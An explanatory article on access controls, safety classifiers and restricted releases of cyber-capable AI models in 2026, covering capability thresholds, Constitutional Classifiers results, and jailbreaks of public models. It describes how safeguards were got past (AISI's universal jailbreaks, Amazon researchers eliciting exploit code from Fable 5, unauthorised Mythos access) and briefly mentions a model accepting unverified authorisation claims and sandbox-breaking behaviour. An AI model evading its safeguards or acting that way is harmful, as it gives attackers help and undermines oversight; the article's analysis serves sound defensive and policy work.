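# Access controls and monitoring for releasing AI models with dangerous capabilities to the public

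## What it means to release an AI model with dangerous capabilities

A developer releases an AI model when it lets people outside the company use it. Releasing most software is mainly a commercial decision, but releasing the strongest AI models of 2026 is also a security decision. A model that can repair a company's code can also find weaknesses in someone else's, and a model that helps biologists may also help a person who wants to make a biological weapon. Developers therefore limit who may use these models and for what. They release some only to a few approved organisations, and others to every subscriber with certain requests blocked. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done both with the same model, which it sells under two names.

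The matter became urgent within about a year. OpenAI tests its models on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player must break into a deliberately weakened computer system to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The flaws in these exercises are planted, so a high score does not show that a model can break into a well-maintained network. OpenAI nevertheless expected its next models to continue the trend.

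### Published weights and hosted access

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it uses to compute each answer. If a developer publishes these weights, the model is called an open-weight model. Anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how it is used or block requests. They can also train it further, including to stop it from refusing certain requests. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than anyone thought, the developer cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

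With hosted access, the weights stay on servers that belong to the developer or to a cloud company such as Amazon. The customer sends text to the servers and gets text back. All the controls described below depend on every request passing through the provider's machines. The provider can inspect a request before it reaches the model, withhold the answer, keep a copy of the exchange, limit how quickly the customer can send requests, or close the account.

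There are two ways around the arrangement. The first is to steal the weights. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company encrypted its checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) for this reason when it prepared GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026. The second is distillation, in which a customer trains another model on a large number of the original model's outputs. This gives the customer a partial copy that no provider controls. Anthropic claims that illicit distillation of Claude takes place on an industrial scale. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company also claims that its newest countermeasures cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%.

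Developers were holding models back before models had the capabilities that now prompt them to do so. In early 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and called it too dangerous to release immediately. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* recounts that the concerns were fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI released a small version first, larger ones over the following months, and the full weights that November. Because the weights ended up freely available online, the staged release could only delay public access to the full model.

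*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an arrangement in which people use an AI system as a tool but the developer never hands it over. The developer tries to keep the dangerous abilities out of general reach while leaving the safe ones open. This requires restricting what people can do with the system and preventing them from undoing the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Software that runs on the user's own hardware is easier to modify or reverse-engineer, so Shevlane expected structured access to work best through cloud services. In 2022 he could point only to early examples, but by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were selling their strongest models in this way.

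### Flaws, exploits and patches

Much of the argument over these models concerns software, and a case from Poland illustrates the main terms. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, used OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the operating system of routers made by the company MikroTik. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it to break in. Defenders build exploits too, because a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw matters, and the Polish researchers tested their findings on real systems. A zero-day is a flaw that the people who could fix it do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to work on it. CERT Polska coordinated the disclosure with MikroTik, which released patches, updates that remove flaws but protect only the routers whose operators install them. OpenAI's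 *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, which presents the case as a success for the company's products, says the patches stopped the attacks CERT Polska had observed.

Suppose one of the researchers had asked the model to write a program that uses one of these flaws to take over a router. A criminal could send the same request, word for word. Such a request is called dual-use because it can serve defence or attack, depending on who makes it and why, and its wording may not show which. Biology requests pose the same problem. Most people who send biology research tasks are presumably doing research, but the public version of Anthropic's model blocks most of these tasks, according to Help Net Security.

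Providers screen for dangerous requests partly with a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and outputs and blocks those it judges dangerous. When Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered blocked requests instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the company set the safeguards cautiously and that they would catch some harmless requests. The safeguards intervened, on average, in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure reflects the inconvenience to users but does not show how many dangerous requests got through.

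A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Newer versions of a model do not always resist jailbreaks better. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, did worse than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted the limits at which the new models refuse requests.

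### The controls a provider can combine

A provider of hosted access has roughly five things it can adjust.

- It decides who may enter. It can sell to anyone with a payment card, ask for proof of identity, or admit only organisations that apply and explain their work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) offers Fable to all users and asks organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos.
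- It decides what the model answers, through training, through classifiers, or by passing a request to a weaker model. The boundary need not be the same for everybody. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.
- It sets how much a customer may use and how fast. Caps and prices matter most against somebody who wants to search a great many programs for flaws, or to gather outputs for distillation. Mythos 5.2 has a faster mode at twice the standard price, and Anthropic restricts it to organisations in its verification programmes.
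- It chooses what to record. Stored prompts and outputs make offline monitoring possible, that is, a search after the event, across sessions and accounts, for misuse that no single request shows. Anthropic keeps most customers' data for 30 days for this purpose. Some business customers have zero data retention, under which Anthropic keeps neither prompts nor outputs, and for them the company is trying out automated monitoring that runs on records in the customer's own storage.
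- It can end access, for one account, for a group, or for everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page carries an earlier announcement that the company had restored access to Fable 5, a reversal that makes sense only for a hosted model. Closing an account stops further requests. An exploit that the user has already received stays with the user.

These settings can substitute for one another. The more strictly a provider limits who can use a model, the more requests it can let the model answer. Fable and Mythos are the clearest example, since they share the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. An access tier is a level of permission that combines these settings to determine which users may make which kinds of request.

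OpenAI offers approved security workers tiers of access through a programme called Daybreak, and the tiers can differ greatly. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports tests of how often models responded to requests for advanced cybersecurity work, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits together. The generally available GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests, the version for members of the Daybreak Blue tier to 2%, and the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber to 95%. Approval for Daybreak Blue therefore made almost no difference for this class of request, and any benefit to its members came in other kinds of work.

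Tightening a control also hinders honest users. When OpenAI tightened the default cyber limits of the GPT-6.2 models, it acknowledged that this would restrict some legitimate vulnerability research, according to Infobae. It also conceded that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for the cybersecurity tasks OpenAI permits.

### Capability thresholds

At least on paper, a company applies stricter controls because of what it finds a model can do. The large developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the levels in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out the form such a policy should take. If an indicator of risk reaches a stated level, the safeguards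 must reach a matching level, and if they cannot, the company pauses development or deployment.

Most frameworks tie the trigger to capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, says the computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. The likelihood and severity of harm would be the best guide, but nobody can estimate them reliably. Capability falls between the two, both in how relevant it is and in how hard it is to assess.

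OpenAI has two such levels for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations at scale, for example by automating a whole attack on reasonably hardened targets (systems their owners have taken care to protect) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real operations. A model is Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets, given only a general goal.

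OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and GPT-6 Astra Critical, and released both. Astra's Critical rating led the company to strengthen its protections for both customer use and internal work on the model. The rating describes the underlying model, and ordinary subscribers do not get all of its capabilities. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not make Astra's cyber abilities equally accessible to everyone.

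A model rated Critical can still fail against well-protected systems. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which also has the rating, on flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August 2026. The model ran code of its choosing on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. But no model succeeded against a fully protected target, Infobae reports, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

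Anthropic defines two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons, and a model reaches it by giving significant help to people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 covers help to expert teams with some resources, on novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. A model can therefore reach CB-1 without reaching CB-2.

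All of these definitions use terms without numerical thresholds, such as "reasonably" hardened, "many" systems and "significant" help. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what counts as significant. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. The scores date from 2025 and measure written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore. But the study found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as serious as pausing development. Such wording leaves much to the discretion of the company that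 wants to sell the model.

### Releases in 2026

- Early April: Anthropic begins a strictly limited distribution of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group, less than three months after it had judged no existing safeguards sufficient, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out.
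- By 10 August: GPT-5.6 Sol is in use, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) adds GPT-5.6-Cyber and two tiers for approved defenders.
- 3 September: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical cyber level.
- 30 September: Google withholds Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).
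- 5 November: OpenAI introduces GPT-6 Cyber, at first for a small number of approved customers, as reported by Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.
- 9 November: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 to all users and Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that it has approved.
- 17 November: OpenAI publishes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the Critical cyber level and both open to ChatGPT subscribers.
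- 2 December: OpenAI announces GPT-6.2 Cyber, with early access for eligible customers, according to ETV Bharat's *సైబర్ భద్రతకు OpenAI కొత్త అస్త్రం* (2026).

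## The case for keeping such models from the public

When Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, it said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. The argument for such a decision is that a capable enough model gives attackers abilities that most of them could not get elsewhere. Safeguards sometimes fail, so the developer cannot count on them to keep those abilities from a public user. Some of the harm would be permanent, so the developer also cannot release the model and simply reverse the decision if it goes badly. Defenders, however, can use the same abilities to repair software. They should therefore have the model first, and the public should have it later or never.

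### Two restricted releases

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to developers less committed to safety, and its programme of the same name was meant to give defenders a head start.

About 50 organisations received Mythos Preview. Eleven were launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and the rest built or maintained critical software. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test compiled programs, and simulate attacks on their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.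 The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and health care. It chose them because of the damage a successful attack on their code could do. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When one of these organisations repairs its code, it protects everyone who depends on that code, without their needing access to the model.

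OpenAI's restriction of November 2026 was narrower than Anthropic's, which had withheld a general-purpose model and therefore all its harmless uses. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained for security work, partly so that it would refuse fewer dual-use requests. Shao reports that OpenAI opened it only to selected customers already approved for advanced security work, because attackers could use it too. The public could still use GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber limits.

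### What the restricted models can do

Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another flaw was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine. Developers had patched all of these by the time of the announcement. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details, which can later prove that the company had them in April. Outsiders could not check the count until the details were released.

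The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, independently tested the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. On one range, The Last Ones, a full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts around 20 hours. The news site The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Performance was still improving when the model reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

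Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the same range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. These results show that a model could carry out a long attack without help, but not that it could break into a well-run company, because The Last Ones simulates what AISI calls a small, weakly defended network.

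OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the model reproduced 1,724 flaws and produced working exploits for 948, of which 588 were previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 on the same testing system, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports. OpenAI ran the Linux study itself, and the exploits work only if the attacker already has ordinary access to the machine.

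Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), said the new flaws turned up even after several generations of frontier models had helped harden the browser. The stronger model would therefore have given attackers flaws that earlier searches had missed, which supports withholding it. But the result also complicates the case for withholding, because one round of repairs is not enough and defenders would need a new head start with each new model.

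In December AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which it built with the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a firm doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks and software on its machines to detect attacks. AISI did not plant a route in. The models had no login credentials and had to obtain the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, from the research network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, although OpenAI says it completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts.

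Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older Astra. OpenAI sells both models to the public, but AISI ran them with their cyber safeguards switched off. This worries supporters of withholding such models, because a subscriber who got past the safeguards would have a capable cyberattack tool for a few hundred dollars.

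The test favoured the models. A configuration error let them reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect, no security team was watching, and AISI had turned off a Windows credential-protection feature because it did not work well in the simulation. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

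In the evaluation described earlier, the security firm Irregular found that no model got past a fully protected target. This is compatible with AISI's finding, because AISI's network lacked some protections that a fully defended one would have. Together, the two findings suggest that the danger is greatest for organisations with ordinary gaps in their defences and least for the few that have closed them. Most schools, hospitals and utilities with small security budgets have such gaps.

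### Why safeguards may not be enough

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need "highly robust safeguards". It said it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic may have finished the work in those seven days, or it may have accepted weaker safeguards than the ones it had described. Either way, the public could use a Mythos-level model whose safeguards had almost no public record. In November, OpenAI's newest models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra had, which suggests that a developer's safeguards can also weaken from one model to the next.

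Safeguards that rarely fail can still allow a lot of harm. Suppose attackers make 10,000 serious attempts and the safeguards stop 99% of them. If each of the remaining 100 yields a working exploit for widely used software, the total harm could be large. Withholding the model prevents all of these attempts. This argument is weaker when misuse requires a long series of requests, because the provider has many chances to detect it.

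A developer cannot always repair the damage from a release by closing access afterwards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, recalls that in 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. Other attackers later used some of the leaked code in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks in recent history. The comparison fits exploits better than hosted models, because anyone can copy an exploit, as they could the agency's tools.

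### A head start for defenders

Few advocates of withholding models expect it to work for long. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues that "restricting release only buys time", because other companies, including Chinese ones, will develop similar abilities. Anthropic estimated in June that many competitors would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its own programme for defenders, writing in August that "defenders have a narrowing window to prepare".

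The value of this delay depends on how much defenders repair before it ends. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, but Anthropic acknowledged that checking, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. *Too Dangerous to Deploy* points out that organisations have for years taken weeks or months to install patches after their release. Until a hospital patches a flaw that Glasswing has found, attackers can still exploit it. Meanwhile, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, though the count does not show which models the attackers used.

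Anthropic refused to release Mythos Preview to the public, but its stated goal was to let users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale" once it could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. Anthropic never argued for keeping the ability from the public permanently, so the disagreement is over how good the safeguards must be before release.

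The argument for giving defenders a head start is also specific to software. *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that a model that finds flaws can help defenders patch them almost as readily as it helps attackers, and that other risks may need a different approach. Biologists cannot immunize people against a novel weapon before it exists. Because a head start would help defenders much less in biology, the case for withholding a model there has to rest on the severity of the harm and the weakness of safeguards.

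### The marketing objection

Some analysts dismissed these limited releases as a way to create hype. Companies do have a commercial motive, because a company that calls its model too dangerous for the public is also telling corporate buyers how powerful it is. Shao describes OpenAI's cybersecurity business as an important path to more corporate sales, and GPT-6 Cyber was the company's fourth security model of the year.

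The objection also has technical support. The security firm AISLE found that freely downloadable models could detect several of the flaws that Anthropic had highlighted, including some of the decades-old ones. However, its researchers already knew where the flaws were and gave the models only the code containing them. Spencer Whitman of the AI security firm Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part was finding a weak point among millions of lines of code and confirming that it led to a real exploit. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security thought smaller models might achieve comparable results, but only if their users had more skill and better tools. If he is right, withholding Mythos Preview hindered unskilled attackers much more than experts.

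According to Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities*, sceptics also argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and the original Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, a difference too small to establish a lead. The sceptics' argument is a fair criticism of any claim that Anthropic's model was unique, but it is weaker evidence that either model was safe to release, since a serious intrusion can go undiscovered for months.

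AISI, which sells no models, also found Mythos Preview a step up from earlier models, so hype cannot explain the whole episode. But the independent evidence in April came from a weakly defended network and fell well short of supporting Anthropic's claim that the model surpassed nearly all human experts. Stronger evidence came in December, but it was about OpenAI's models.

### Leaks from the restricted circle

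Unauthorised people can still gain access to a model restricted to trusted organisations. According to Fortune (2026), Bloomberg reported in April that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission since its release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location using information that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training start-up. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group communicated through a private Discord channel and gained access on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. Its members reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but they still had access about two weeks later.

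Anthropic did not confirm the intrusion at the time. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems and had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected. The account therefore depends on Bloomberg's reporting, although *Too Dangerous to Deploy* treats the intrusion as established.

If the report is accurate, supporters of withholding can answer that a handful of curious people is a far smaller exposure than the entire public, and that Anthropic could close their access once it found them. This is less reassuring about the most capable attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, which have more means than a Discord group to recruit or deceive a contractor and more reason to hide what they do with the model. Access has also expanded from about 50 organisations to about 200, each with its own staff and suppliers. Anthropic required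 the new organisations to meet its security standards first, and OpenAI added protections against stolen credentials to GPT-6 Cyber. Both measures make a leak less likely, but every new organisation also adds people whose accounts an intruder could use.

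## The case for public release with dangerous requests blocked

Project Glasswing limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations. This kept the model from most attackers, but also from every programmer, lawyer and student outside those organisations, very few of whom wanted to break into a computer network. Most of what a strong model can do is harmless and useful, and a provider that runs the model on its own servers can release it to the public and try to block dangerous requests.

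In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with dangerous requests blocked. It has the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5. OpenAI followed in September with GPT-6 Astra, whose public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers could use the model for such requests at first, and approved defenders would get access later.

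The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the filters by comparing Fable with what users would otherwise have had. Anthropic was never going to offer the public an unfiltered Mythos, so the practical alternative was using the weaker Claude Opus all of the time. With Fable, users were switched to Opus only about 5% of the time. This is a good argument that users benefit, but it leaves out the harm to everyone else if the filters failed, so the case for release also depends on how well the filters work.

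### How the layers work

A developer first trains the model to decline dangerous requests. OpenAI put particular effort into this safeguard for Astra. In the company's own tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a success rate of about one in twelve may still be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

Refusal training can also get worse from one version to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the September successors to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. This matters for dual-use requests, since a criminal can claim to be testing a client's network.

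Safety classifiers add a second layer of protection outside the model. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. They can block a request before the model answers it, or stop an answer partway through. Anthropic then passes the request to a weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. According to Axios, Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. A user whose harmless question triggers a classifier therefore still gets an answer, while an attacker gets less help than Fable 5 could have given.

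To decide what the cyber classifiers should block, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- Prohibited requests offer attackers far more than they offer defenders. Examples are writing ransomware, sabotaging a water plant and stealing data. Anthropic intends to block all of them.
- High-risk dual-use requests are part of a security professional's normal work but look just like an attack. They include breaking into a client's network to test it, developing exploits, and finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. Anthropic blocks these too, until it has better ways to limit them to people it trusts.
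- Low-risk dual-use requests lean towards defence, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic allows many and blocks a large fraction.
- Benign requests include debugging, installing patches and analysing logs. Anthropic does not mean to block any of these, though the classifiers sometimes do.

The classifier blocks a large fraction of requests in the low-risk category because of the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. A classifier scores each request, and it makes mistakes near the boundary between harmless and dangerous. If Anthropic set the threshold exactly where danger begins, some dangerous requests would score just below it and get through. A lower threshold catches more of these but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5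 than for any earlier model.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A trick that makes a request look slightly safer than it is may only give the user access to answers within the margin, which are unlikely to do harm.

OpenAI also applies stricter refusals to accounts it has flagged as higher risk, and it considers more of the surrounding context when monitoring them. Both companies add offline monitoring.

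Anthropic says that no single layer is a perfect defence, so it relies on several together. Suppose the model's training stops 90% of dangerous requests and the classifier stops 99%. If the two fail independently, one dangerous request in a thousand gets past both. They probably do not fail independently, because a prompt that disguises its purpose may get past both. The true figure would then lie between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. How much each extra layer helps depends on how differently it works from the others.

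### What the published tests found

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described an early version of Anthropic's method. The developers start with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what is not, such as explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes sample requests and answers for each rule, and other software translates, rewords and disguises them. The developers train two classifiers on this material. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful. To cover a new danger, the developers rewrite the rules and retrain the classifiers.

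The researchers mainly wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Someone without expertise who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need detailed, correct answers to many questions in a row, and could not tell which answers were wrong. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten would be of little use to that person.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a first version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, although some participants extracted harmful information.

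That first version also refused too many harmless requests to be sold, so the researchers built a lighter one. It refused over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts of kinds not included in its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on Anthropic's consumer service by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Although this version was mild enough to sell, it had faced only automated tests, not the thousands of hours of human attack that the first version survived.

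A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that had to do well on both counts. More testing had exposed weaknesses in classifiers that read requests and answers separately, so the researchers replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request that led to it. The new classifier was harder to fool but used 50% more compute.

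To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front. It screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. Because it refuses nothing by itself, it can afford to be suspicious of a lot. In the final system the cheap stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal values that the main model computes anyway while it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the two scores:

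final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier work better together than either does alone. Their errors are more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers, as expected of layers that use different information.

This time, participants tried to get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single method got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model's answers.

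| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe with classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is certain, but the gain in robustness is less so because testers found so few vulnerabilities. They found one in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate they would have found three or four, so the difference may be partly luck. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside it did find some for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

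Both studies came from Anthropic, and their tests concerned weapons rather than software. One working exploit can be enough to cause serious damage, so the attackers' failure to get all eight answers is less reassuring for Fable 5's cybersecurity risks. The refusal rate does not carry over either, because Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects with a wider margin. They intervened in up to 5% of sessions at launch. That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%, since a session can contain many requests, but users of Fable 5 clearly met its filters far more often than the earlier rate would suggest.

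Outside testers have had more success. AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Within hours, AISI also developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 that worked in single exchanges, and it extended this to longer tasks within days, though the analysis does not call that jailbreak universal. The analysis treats such weaknesses as unavoidable because a classifier learns the boundary between safe and dangerous from examples and can only approximate it. AISI's staff are far more skilled than most attackers, but their results show that the filters can be beaten. The case for release therefore has to rest on how much a typical failure gives away and how soon the provider fixes it.

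### The Amazon report

Fable 5 had its first public test of this kind within days. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past the model's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June in a call about something else. The next day the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users.

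Anthropic says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models on the same problems. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. On this evidence, the technique gave an attacker no more help than a weaker model would have.

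Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets the user into the safety margin, or sometimes slightly into ambiguous requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of them. Anthropic called the Amazon technique minor and said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

The label is questionable. Finding flaws that other models can also find does belong in the margin, but developing exploits is on Anthropic's own list of high-risk requests, which Fable 5 should block. Anthropic can reply that this exploit was trivial because every model could write it. Even so, the filter let through a type of request it was supposed to stop.

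Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, also thought the reaction was excessive. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she says that the researchers asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that all AI models need to be able to answer them. Her view carries weight because she had read the report, although it was Anthropic, a party to the dispute, that showed it to her.

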